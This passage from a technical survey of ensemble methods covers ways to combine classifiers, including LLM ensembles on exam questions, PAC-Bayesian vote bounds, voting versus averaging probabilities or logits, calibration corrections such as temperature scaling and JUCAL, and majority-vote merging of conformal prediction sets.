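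The first test used 4,183 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset, each turned into one true and one false statement. The twelve models had accuracies from 66% to 83%, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.55. The Gaussian model reproduced how many of the twelve were wrong at once on the same statement. This is a stronger check than matching pairs of models, which the fitting procedure does by design.

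| Test error | Medical questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate models, best ensemble size | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Turkmen and colleagues' selection, best ensemble size | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| All models | 18.8% | 17.1% |

On the medical questions, the method chose two OpenAI models first, then models from three other developers. Ranking by accuracy would have put OpenAI models in the first four places. A standard method that lacks the error-overlap term picked the eleventh most accurate model third and did no better than the best single model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the selection method again worked best with four to six models. On film reviews, where the models were 91% to 96% accurate and had a correlation of 0.90, all the methods performed about equally.

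The improvement over the best single model is 0.8 to 1 percentage points, roughly the standard deviation across the repeated tests, and it disappears beyond about eight models. This is partly because twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of answers, but only about 6,700 statements were available to fill in the lookup table, so many patterns were rare or missing. A weighted vote of all twelve models, which needs no table, had an error of 18.2%.

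If all twelve models had the average accuracy of 74.6% and a correlation of 0.55, adding more models like them could not reduce the vote's error below 18.6%. A plain majority vote among the twelve had an error of 18.9%, much lower than the average model's but still higher than the best model's.

### A guarantee for one weighted vote

Most PAC-Bayesian guarantees for a vote bound another quantity, such as the voters' average error or the tandem loss, and then multiply that bound by 2 or 4. Zantedeschi and others (2021) avoid this multiplication by placing a probability distribution over sets of voting weights and bounding the average error of the resulting votes, but their guarantee applies to a classifier that draws new weights for every prediction. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) extend it to a single draw of weights that the user keeps, in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic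 Majority Vote*.

They start with a distribution $P$ over the weights, fixed before seeing the data, and learn a second distribution $Q$ from $n$ examples. They draw one set of weights $w$ from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data and the draw, the training error $\hat R$ and true error $R$ of that one vote satisfy

$$\operatorname{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\frac1n\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right]$$

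The bound has the same form as Letarte and colleagues' bound for networks of yes-or-no units, but it limits the majority vote's own error. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 5%, a log ratio of 100 and $\delta=0.05$, the vote's true error is at most about 8.9%, compared with 17.7% when the bound went through the average share of wrong votes. Bastian and colleagues train the weights by minimizing this bound directly, and also derive a looser version that is easier to optimize.

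They tested the method on nine two-class and six multiclass datasets. The voters were simple threshold rules or decision trees from random forests, not neural networks, although the theorem allows any finite set of voters chosen independently of the data used to compute the guarantee. In the multiclass tests, they built two votes, training each vote's trees on one half of the data and evaluating that vote on the other half. The guarantee in these tests covers the average error of the two votes.

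On MNIST's handwritten digits, the new method guaranteed an error of at most 16.0%, and the test error was 14.8%. The method based on twice the average error gave a much weaker guarantee of 47.2%. On a protein dataset, the new method gave a bound of 59.2%, while the older methods gave useless bounds above 100%. But a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better classifier. On a dataset for predicting income, the new method gave a bound of 26.8% and had a test error of 24.1% in all ten runs, which suggests that the vote always picked the more common class. An older method had a much weaker bound of 41.0% but a test error of only 16.2%.

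### An error rate is not the confidence in one answer

All these bounds apply to averages over many inputs. Two ensembles can have the same average error, disagreement, tandem loss and majority error, and still differ in how reliable each vote count is. The table shows two possible ensembles of five networks that match the example. Both have a polarization of 4/3, and networks that are wrong on the same input always give the same wrong answer. In both, the majority is wrong on 1,400 of 30,000 inputs, or 4.7%.

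| Vote | Ensemble A: right | Ensemble A: wrong | Ensemble B: right | Ensemble B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 22,475 | 50 | 22,525 | 200 |
| 4 to 1 | 5,050 | 500 | 4,850 | 100 |
| 3 to 2 | 1,075 | 850 | 1,225 | 1,100 |

A 4-to-1 vote is right 91% of the time in ensemble A and 98% in ensemble B, but ensemble B makes four times as many unanimous mistakes. Every bound in this section that uses only those averages gives the same value for both ensembles. The 4.7% error rate also does not apply to a particular 3-to-2 vote, which is wrong nearly half the time in both ensembles.

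With ten classes, an answer can win with two votes out of five if the other three go to different classes. Kim and colleagues doubt that users would be satisfied with such an answer, even when it is correct. They suggest also measuring how often more than half of the members are wrong, and their bounds limit this rate too. This measure is a stricter test of the ensemble, but it is still an average over inputs.

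## Is it better to count votes or to average probabilities, as deep ensembles do?

In the first example, counting the five networks' votes and averaging their probabilities gave very different confidence in the same answer. The two rules can also choose different classes.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble in four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies because it is the NLL of the training labels.
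2. Start each network from its own random weights and train it on the full training set in its own random order. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
3. Optionally, add adversarial training. This changes each training input slightly in a direction that raises the loss, by 1% of the input's range by default, and trains the network on both versions with the same label.
4. Average the networks' probabilities with equal weights. The default is five networks.

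Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

Their 2016 results on ImageNet, without adversarial training, show how quickly the benefit levels off.

| Networks | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
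| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks give about 88% of the improvement that ten give on both measures. On two sets of digit images, the ensembles also had better accuracy and NLL than the same number of dropout runs through one network. When networks trained on digits were tested on pictures of letters, the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster with each added network than dropout's did with each added run, and dropout still gave very confident predictions for some letters. Adversarial training helped less as the ensemble grew, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not consider it strictly necessary.

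### Three rules on one input

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three networks give A a probability of 0.55 while two give it 0.05. A wins the vote by 3 to 2, but its mean probability is 0.35.

A third rule averages log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds of 0.55 are 0.20 and those of 0.05 are −2.94, so the average over the networks is −1.06, or a probability of 0.26. With more than two classes, the equivalent rule averages the networks' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

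| Rule | Probability of A | NLL if A is true | NLL if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.26 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Average NLL of the five networks | – | 1.56 | 0.50 |

The vote share has the lowest expected NLL if A is the true label on more than about 47% of such inputs. Averaging log-odds is best if A is true on less than about 30% of them, and averaging probabilities is best in between.

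The rules differ most in how much weight they give to confident networks. If the two dissenters lower their probability for A from 0.05 to 0.01, the vote share stays at 0.60, the mean probability falls slightly to 0.33, and the probability from the log-odds rule drops from 0.26 to 0.15. If the original five forecasts rested on independent evidence, as in Condorcet's calculation, adding the log-odds instead of averaging them would be correct and would give A a probability of only 0.5%.

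### What counting discards and what it resists

Counting votes discards each network's confidence. Multiplying every network's log-odds by the same large number pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the mean probability approaches the vote share. In the example, the mean rises above one half when the multiplier reaches about 8. Counting votes is therefore the same as averaging probabilities after rounding each one to 0 or 1.

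Votes are also coarse, since with five voters a class can have only six possible vote shares. Adding one imaginary vote for every class avoids an infinite NLL when the correct class gets no votes, but with five voters and ten classes it lowers a unanimous winner's share from 1 to 6/15, or 0.4.

In return, a vote limits the damage from one overconfident network. Suppose four networks give A a probability of 0.6 and a fifth gives it 0.0001. The vote share is 0.8, the mean probability is 0.48 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.18, so both kinds of averaging put A below 0.5 even though four of the five networks put it above. One member of five can move the vote share or the mean probability by at most 0.2, but it can move the mean log-odds by any amount.

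### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The probabilities also allow the entropy split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If $p_m$ is the forecast of network $m$, $\bar p$ the mean forecast and $H$ the entropy, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)+I$$

The remainder $I$, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. If a network is chosen at random and a label is drawn from its forecast, $I$ is how much learning which network was chosen would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. In the 3-to-2 example, the mean forecast has an entropy of 0.93 bits and the networks' forecasts have an average entropy of 0.71 bits, which leaves 0.22 bits of disagreement.

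Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by calculating how far each network's forecast is from the mean forecast, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adding up the results. The sum, 1.12 bits here, is exactly $M$ times the mutual information. The two networks that confidently disagree with the majority contribute 0.76 bits.

Vote entropy, the disagreement measure from query by committee, is the mutual information after rounding each forecast to give its most likely class probability 1. A rounded forecast has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty counts as disagreement. The table shows the effect for four sets of forecasts, in bits.

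| Probabilities of A | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.55, two at 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Three at 0.55, two at 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Three at 0.51, two at 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |
| Five at 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, all five networks choose A but with very different confidence, and vote entropy misses this disagreement. In the third row, vote entropy is close to its maximum even though the networks nearly agree. In the last row, both measures correctly show no disagreement, but only the entropy of the mean shows that the networks are close to guessing.

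### When averaging is guaranteed to help

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of rules with one adjustable number, $r$. For each class, the rule raises the networks' probabilities to the power $r$, averages them and takes the $r$-th root. It then rescales the results to add up to one. Probability averaging is the case $r=1$, and log-odds averaging is the limit as $r$ approaches zero. When $r$ is very large, the rule in effect uses the highest probability that any network gives the class, and when $r$ is very negative, it uses the lowest.

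They prove that if $r$ is between 0 and 1, the combined forecast never has a higher NLL than its members have on average, on any input and for any true label. First, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so before rescaling the combination does at least as well as its members do on average. Second, the results for all classes add up to at most one before rescaling, so rescaling never lowers the probability of the true label. *JUCAL* uses the first step, which is enough for probability averaging, to justify deep ensembles.

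In the 3-to-2 example, both kinds of averaging have a lower NLL than the networks do on average, whichever label is true. The vote share has a higher one if B is true. It is also an average, but of forecasts rounded to certainty, so the theorem guarantees only that it is no worse than those rounded forecasts, whose NLL becomes infinite after a single mistake.

When $r$ is outside the range from 0 to 1, combining forecasts can make them worse. Suppose two networks both give "dog" 0.6, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to "cat" and the other gives it to "wolf". Taking the highest probability for each class and rescaling lowers "dog" to 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, even though both networks gave it 0.6. When $r$ is negative, combining fails where the networks disagree strongly.

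In Razafindralambo and colleagues' tests on images and text, the best $r$ was close to the range covered by the theorem's guarantee. The theorem doesn't establish whether averaging probabilities or log-odds is better, and the ensemble can still be worse than its best member.

### Comparisons on the same networks

In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks* (2022), Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues trained two sets of five networks and combined each set in both ways. They trained one set with strong regularisation, including heavily distorted training images, which made the networks underconfident, and the other with weak regularisation, which made them overconfident. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

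| Networks | Average of | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | Probabilities | 89.5% | 84.3% | 5.2% | 0.347 |
| Underconfident | Logits | 89.6% | 88.0% | 2.5% | 0.328 |
| Overconfident | Probabilities | 88.7% | 89.4% | 3.0% | 0.407 |
| Overconfident | Logits | 88.9% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 0.542 |

The choice of rule for combining the networks' outputs hardly affects accuracy, but it changes the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of two or more. Averaging logits raises confidence, which improves calibration for underconfident networks and worsens it for overconfident ones. Results on a set of clothing images showed the same pattern.

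Higher confidence is a drawback on inputs that the networks cannot classify. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues added so much noise to clothing images that they expected every answer to be wrong. The underconfident ensemble's mean confidence on these images was 81% with averaged probabilities and 99.8% with averaged logits. They therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical uses, even where averaging logits gives better calibration on ordinary test data.

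Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, prefer averaging logits when ensemble members receive different kinds of input, such as the sound and the picture of a video. They report that this is more accurate and gives well-calibrated predictions without correction. One possible reason is that sound and picture provide partly separate evidence, so it is more appropriate for one confident network to outweigh the rest.

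Direct comparisons of voting with averaging are less informative about calibration. In *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Schulze, Ebert and colleagues (2025) trained five small classifiers on top of one frozen network and combined their predictions by averaging and by majority vote. They did this for eight network designs on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Accuracy differed between the two methods by at most 0.14 percentage points. Voting gave a lower ECE in eight of the nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.63 points. They did not measure NLL.

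These ECE figures were probably not computed from vote shares. For ResNet18, one of the designs, the vote was 75.0% accurate with an ECE of 4.25%. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the mean confidence was at most 79.2%. The average vote share of five classifiers that share a frozen network would probably be much higher. Schulze and colleagues do not specify how they assigned a confidence to a vote.

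Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared voting and averaging only on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, four 110-layer networks trained from different random starts reached 95.4% with averaged probabilities and 95.1% with a vote, while the best single network reached 94.0%. Four 8-layer networks reached 90.7% with averaging and 90.0% with voting.

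Voting did better when Ju and colleagues added one overconfident network to an ensemble of different designs. The accuracy of probability averaging fell from 94.6% to 89.7%, while the accuracy of voting fell only from 94.3% to 94.1%. The set-up probably exaggerates this difference. In the examples that Ju and colleagues list, the two other networks shown never give the correct class a probability above 0.232. With ten classes, that is the highest probability a network can give if softmax is mistakenly applied twice, $e/(e+9)$. Any network with normal confidence would dominate an average with such members.

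Voting does not protect an ensemble against many weak members. When Ju and colleagues added five poorly trained networks, each about 83% accurate, to four good ones, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.2% with voting and from 94.6% to 90.1% with probability averaging.

Much applied work reports only accuracy, which does not show whether predictions with an averaged probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. For example, Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification*, averaged the probabilities of fifteen classifiers that sort malicious programs into 17 families. The average was 80.2% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the best single classifier.

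### Using both, and having only labels

A system can choose the class by vote and use the probabilities to decide whether to trust that choice. *SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) does this with three networks that can stop computing early on easy inputs. Computation stops if at least two networks agree and their confidence passes a statistical test against a threshold. The test is needed because a majority vote can hide the voters' uncertainty. With a quorum of three, the networks that give A 0.55 in the 3-to-2 example would win the vote but fail any threshold above 0.55. However, the test uses only the winning side's confidence, so it would ignore two dissenting networks that were almost certain of another class.

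Counting votes is the only option when the voters return labels without probabilities, as human annotators, rule-based programs and some commercial models do. It is also safer when the members' scores are on different scales and there is no labelled data to align them. For decision trees grown until every leaf holds one example, the choice doesn't matter. Each tree gives its predicted class a probability of 1, so the mean probability equals the vote share.

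Turning label-only votes into probabilities requires labelled inputs. To estimate, with a standard error of five percentage points, how often a 3-to-2 vote is right, about 100 inputs with such a vote are enough. In ensemble A of the previous section, only 6.4% of inputs produce a 3-to-2 vote, so collecting those 100 takes about 1,600 labelled inputs.

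## Are ensemble probabilities calibrated, and how can they be corrected?

Vote shares are calibrated if each class is correct as often as its share implies. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab et al., 2026) illustrates this with multiple-choice questions that 100 annotators answer. If the four options get 60, 20, 10 and 10 votes, then over all questions with this split they must be correct 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. In the example, 20 questions have this split, and the options are correct 12, 4, 2 and 2 times, which matches exactly. Another 20 questions split 80, 10, 5 and 5, and the leading option is correct 15 times instead of 16. This is no evidence of miscalibration, because with 20 questions the observed rate typically differs from 80% by about nine points through chance alone.

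This definition is stricter than the ECE, which usually measures calibration only for the leading option. If the leading option were correct on 60% of the questions and the second option on all the others, the ECE would be zero, but the shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would all be wrong.

### Why a raw vote share is too low or too high

In Condorcet's example of eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, but the winning answer's share of the votes averages only 71%. Adding voters widens the gap, because the average share settles at 70% while the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. Singer and colleagues prove a general version for voters who err independently given the correct answer. If no voter keeps a substantial weight as the number of voters grows, the shares become calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy approaches 100%. They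 also prove that the probability Bayes' rule assigns to an answer, given the votes, is calibrated if its assumptions about the voters are true. For the eleven voters above, Bayes' rule gives the winner of a 7-to-4 vote a probability of 0.93, compared with a vote share of 0.64.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Eleven copies of a voter that is right 70% of the time always agree, so the winning share is 100% but the majority is right only 70% of the time. The two effects can cancel on average. If eleven voters with that same accuracy all give the same answer on 41% of questions and vote independently on the rest, the average winning share and the majority's accuracy are both about 83%. The vote looks calibrated overall, but a unanimous vote is right only about 71% of the time, while a 7-to-4 vote is right 93% of the time.

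Singer and colleagues measured calibration on 39 human-annotated datasets. Majority vote was underconfident, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates and combines the votes as if errors were independent, was overconfident, with an ECE of 13.6%. Partly correlated errors would explain both results, because the votes would be stronger evidence than the vote share implies but weaker evidence than independent votes.

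On one of these datasets, annotators judged whether one text follows from another. The vote of ten people had an ECE of 16.9%, while the vote of eleven language models on the same 800 pairs had an ECE of about 2%. The gap may arise because the models share more mistakes than the people do, which would raise the models' vote shares towards their accuracy, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

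### Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes does not guarantee calibration either. The highest probability in the average can never exceed the average of the networks' highest probabilities:

$$\max_k \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_{m,k}(x)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \max_k p_{m,k}(x)$$

If the networks are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its networks are on average, but it cannot be more confident, so it is usually underconfident. For example, if calibrated networks are 80% accurate and their ensemble is 84% accurate, the ensemble's mean confidence is at most 80% and its ECE is at least 4%. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) and Wu and Gales (2021) gave explanations of this kind, which McAfee and Barnes (2025) recount in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*.

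McAfee and Barnes observed the effect in forecasts of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each on simulated climate data that started in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. Each network received three months of ocean temperature, heat and wind data. For each of the next 24 months, it predicted which of four equally common ranges, from cold to warm, the Pacific's temperature would fall into.

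On test simulations of 1850 to 1949, each ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the 24 months, was higher than that of any of its 100 members, but its ECE was worse than almost all of theirs. The ensembles were underconfident mainly when predicting the next few months. At some of these lead times, the best single network had a better NLL than the ensemble because the ensemble's loss of calibration outweighed its gain in accuracy. McAfee and Barnes also found underconfidence when they trained separate ensembles of ten networks for single lead times.

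Ensembling usually improves calibration when the members are overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks without weight decay, the penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10, single networks had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8%, and an ensemble of four had an ECE of 1.8%. On news articles, an ensemble of eight reduced ECE from 10.3% to 2.9%.

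### Fitting a map from votes to accuracy

The most direct repair, histogram binning, replaces the winner's vote share $s$ with the accuracy measured at that share on labelled inputs that no member saw in training:

$$\hat g(s)=\frac{\text{number of inputs with share } s \text{ on which the winner is right}}{\text{number of inputs with share } s}$$

If 4-to-1 votes occur on 200 held-out inputs and the majority is right on 170, the corrected confidence for such votes is 0.85, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correction does not change the winner, so accuracy stays the same. With a large held-out set, it would remove the average gap of 21 points for the eleven independent voters.

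Rare vote counts give noisy estimates. Isotonic regression reduces the noise by assuming that a higher share never means lower accuracy. It chooses the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \bigl(g(s_i)-z_i\bigr)^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the winner is right on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 3-to-2 votes are right on 30 of 50 inputs and 4-to-1 votes on 58 of 100. The second rate is lower, so isotonic regression merges the groups and gives both 88/150, or 0.59. The assumption can fail. It does for the eleven voters who all agree on 41% of questions, because their unanimous votes are less reliable than their 7-to-4 votes.

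### Temperature scaling

With many classes or little labelled data, a map with a single adjustable number is easier to fit. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The usual choice is the value with the lowest NLL on held-out data. With $T=0.5$, the shares 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02.

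Temperature scaling gives a class without votes a probability of zero at every temperature, so in practice one has to replace zero with a small number. If that number is one in a million, a single unanimous mistake adds a large penalty to the NLL, and fitting raises the temperature to reduce it. With two classes and this replacement, a temperature of 5 lowers the probability for a unanimous vote to 0.94, but it also lowers a vote share of 0.8 to 0.57.

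Singer and colleagues tried to improve the result by averaging the probabilities of majority vote, Dawid–Skene and the method to be corrected, and then fitting one temperature to the average. The table gives their ECE results.

| Votes combined by | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Mixing, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 39 human datasets | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Dawid–Skene, 39 human datasets | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
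| Majority vote, 6 large datasets with at least 10 votes per item | 12.3% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Majority vote, eleven language models | 2.0% | 11.9% | 8.5% |

Mixing helps the majority vote but not Dawid–Skene. Temperature scaling alone corrects Dawid–Skene's probabilities well. In the last row, the vote shares were already nearly calibrated and both corrections made them worse, possibly because of the penalty for unanimous mistakes. It is therefore worth checking on separate data whether a correction helps.

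### Before or after pooling

For networks that output probabilities, there are three places to apply a temperature. With $z_m$ the logits of network $m$ and $\bar p$ the mean probability, they are:

$$\frac1M\sum_m \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_m}{T_m}\right),\qquad \frac1M\sum_m \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_m}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \bar p}{T}\right)$$

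The left formula calibrates each network separately, which tends to make their average underconfident. The middle formula fits one temperature, shared by all the networks, to the ensemble's forecast. The right formula, pool-then-calibrate, scales the average and never changes the predicted class. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found almost no difference in NLL or ECE between a shared temperature and pool-then-calibrate. They also compared separate and shared temperatures on four tasks, holding out 1% of the training data.

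| Task | Held-out examples | ECE unscaled | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 networks | 500 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Chemical compounds, 4 networks | 33 | 3.4% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| Forest types, 8 networks | about 4,650 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News articles, 8 networks | 1,200 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened that of the ensemble. For chemical compounds, scaling did poorly partly because 33 examples are too few to fit a temperature, but with 329 examples it was still worse than no scaling.

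Holding out 20% of CIFAR-10 raised the ensemble's error from 4.1% to 4.7%, because the networks had fewer images to train on. With only 50 images held out, a shared temperature raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544. Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend a small held-out set, and in most of their tests 1% to 5% of the data worked best.

A single temperature is sometimes not enough to calibrate an ensemble. In the El Niño ensembles, underconfidence depended on how far ahead the forecast was, so McAfee and Barnes fitted a separate temperature for each month ahead. This brought the ensembles' ECE within the range of their members' and removed the short-range deficit in NLL.

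### Tuning the members together

Another approach is to train slightly overconfident networks, so that their average forecast has about the right confidence. Let $h$ be a training setting, such as the weight decay or the stopping time, $f_m(h)$ the forecast of network $m$, and $\mathcal L$ the loss on held-out data. The usual practice is to choose $h$ to minimize the networks' average loss, $\frac1M\sum_m \mathcal L(f_m(h))$. Joint tuning instead minimizes the loss of the average forecast, $\mathcal L\bigl(\frac1M\sum_m f_m(h)\bigr)$.

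Fredsgaard and Schmidt got the clearest gains from joint early stopping, which ends training when the ensemble's held-out loss stops improving, instead of stopping each network when its own loss does. The networks trained longer, and the ensemble's error and NLL improved. Its ECE improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the chemical compounds task, though the individual networks generally became less calibrated. Temperature scaling gave no significant further benefit.

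Joint tuning of weight decay gave smaller and less consistent gains. On three of the four tasks, the best penalty was weaker for the ensemble than for single networks. Joint tuning reduced the ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 0.1% to 0.4% on forest types. It also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate value requires training a whole ensemble, whereas joint early stopping adds little overhead if the networks train in parallel.

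### Two scaling factors

A single temperature raises or lowers all confidence together. It can't help an ensemble that is too cautious about familiar inputs and too confident about unfamiliar ones. The *JUCAL* method therefore uses one factor for the networks' own uncertainty and another for their disagreement. With $f_m(x)$ the logits of network $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ their mean, the forecast is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

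The factor $c_1$ acts as a temperature. The factor $c_2$ moves the networks' logits away from their mean if it is above 1 and towards it if it is below 1. With $c_2=1$, the formula applies a single temperature to all the networks.

Suppose two networks choose between two classes, A and B. On one input, both networks have log-odds of 1 for class A, so the average probability is 0.73. On another input, their log-odds are 3 and −1, and the average is 0.61. Setting $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=2$ raises the first probability to 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.50. A single temperature applied to both averages could not move them in opposite directions.

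Fitting the method means trying a grid of values for both factors and keeping the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, even for large networks. The method needs every member's probabilities, so it cannot correct an ensemble when only the members' votes are available.

The main tests used language models that others had trained to classify texts, on six datasets, with either all of the training data or a tenth of it. *JUCAL* reports up to 15% lower NLL than existing calibration methods, and up to 20% smaller sets of candidate labels for the same coverage. On most datasets, five networks corrected this way did better than fifty corrected with pool-then-calibrate, at about a tenth of the computation per prediction. The held-out sets were rather large, so it is less clear how well the two factors can be fitted to a few dozen examples.

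### Testing the calibration of epistemic uncertainty

ECE tests the average forecast but does not measure how far the members disagree. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes epistemic calibration, a stricter condition for two-class problems. Among inputs that receive the same set of member probabilities, the frequency of the positive class must equal the mean of that set.

An ensemble's mean forecast can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated when inputs are grouped by how much the members disagree. Suppose a three-member ensemble has a mean forecast of 0.7 on two equally large groups of inputs. In the first group, every member gives 0.7, and the class occurs 80% of the time. In the second, the members give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the class occurs 60% of the time. The class occurs 70% of the time over both groups, so the mean looks calibrated, but it is too low where the members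 agree and too high where they disagree.

Hoarau's measure compares two numbers. One is the variance of the members' probabilities, and the other is their mean squared distance from the observed frequency. In the group with disagreement, these are 0.027 and 0.037. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.6. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) averages such differences over groups of inputs with similar member forecasts:

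$$\mathrm{EECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_{m,b})^2-\mathrm{EU}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of inputs in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the frequency of the class, $\mathrm{conf}_{m,b}$ the average probability from member $m$, and $\mathrm{EU}_b$ the average variance. With five members, dividing each member's probabilities into ten ranges would produce 100,000 groups, most of them empty, so Hoarau suggests forming groups by clustering.

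On a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense, since it fits the problem's straight boundary. A random forest was the worst of the Bayesian and ensemble methods, though its EECE fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. On CIFAR-10, split into ten two-class tasks, the random forest was again the worst of these methods and Bayesian logistic regression was second worst. Networks that drop random units or connections at prediction time did best.

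EECE can show that disagreement contains information that the mean forecast has missed, but it cannot show that the amount of disagreement is right. The mean squared distance of the members' forecasts from the observed frequency always equals their variance plus the squared error of their mean. If the class occurs 70% of the time, members that give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 therefore pass, and so do members that give 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. Hoarau proves the related result that if an ensemble is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its members' forecasts adds no information about the label beyond their mean.

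### Merging prediction sets by majority vote

Instead of one probability, a classifier can give a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier and $n$ held-out labelled examples. For 90% coverage:

1. Give each held-out example a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$.
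3. For a new input, keep every label whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 99 held-out examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the prediction sets are then often larger than necessary. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of input.

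Suppose that several networks each produce a set with 90% coverage. Gasparin and Ramdas, in *Merging Uncertainty Sets via Majority Vote* (2024), propose keeping every label that appears in more than half of the sets. The merged set contains the true label at least 80% of the time, whatever the dependence between the networks. To prove this, let $W$ be the fraction of sets that miss the true label. Each set misses it with probability at most 0.1, so the mean of $W$ is at most 0.1. The merged set misses the label only if $W$ is at least one half. Since $W$ is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

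$$P\bigl(W\ge\tfrac12\bigr)\le\frac{E[W]}{1/2}\le\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.2$$

The limit can be reached, for example when exactly five of ten sets miss the true label on 20% of inputs and the misses are shared equally among the networks. Each set then has 90% coverage, and the merged set has 80%.

Several changes improve the guarantee or shrink the sets:

- With five sets, at least three must miss the label, so the merged set's coverage is at least 1 − 0.1/0.6, or 83%.
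- Sets with 95% coverage give merged coverage of at least 90%, but they contain more labels.
- If five sets miss independently, the merged coverage is 99%. One could then keep only labels that appear in at least four sets and still have 92% coverage. Networks trained on the same data rarely justify this assumption.
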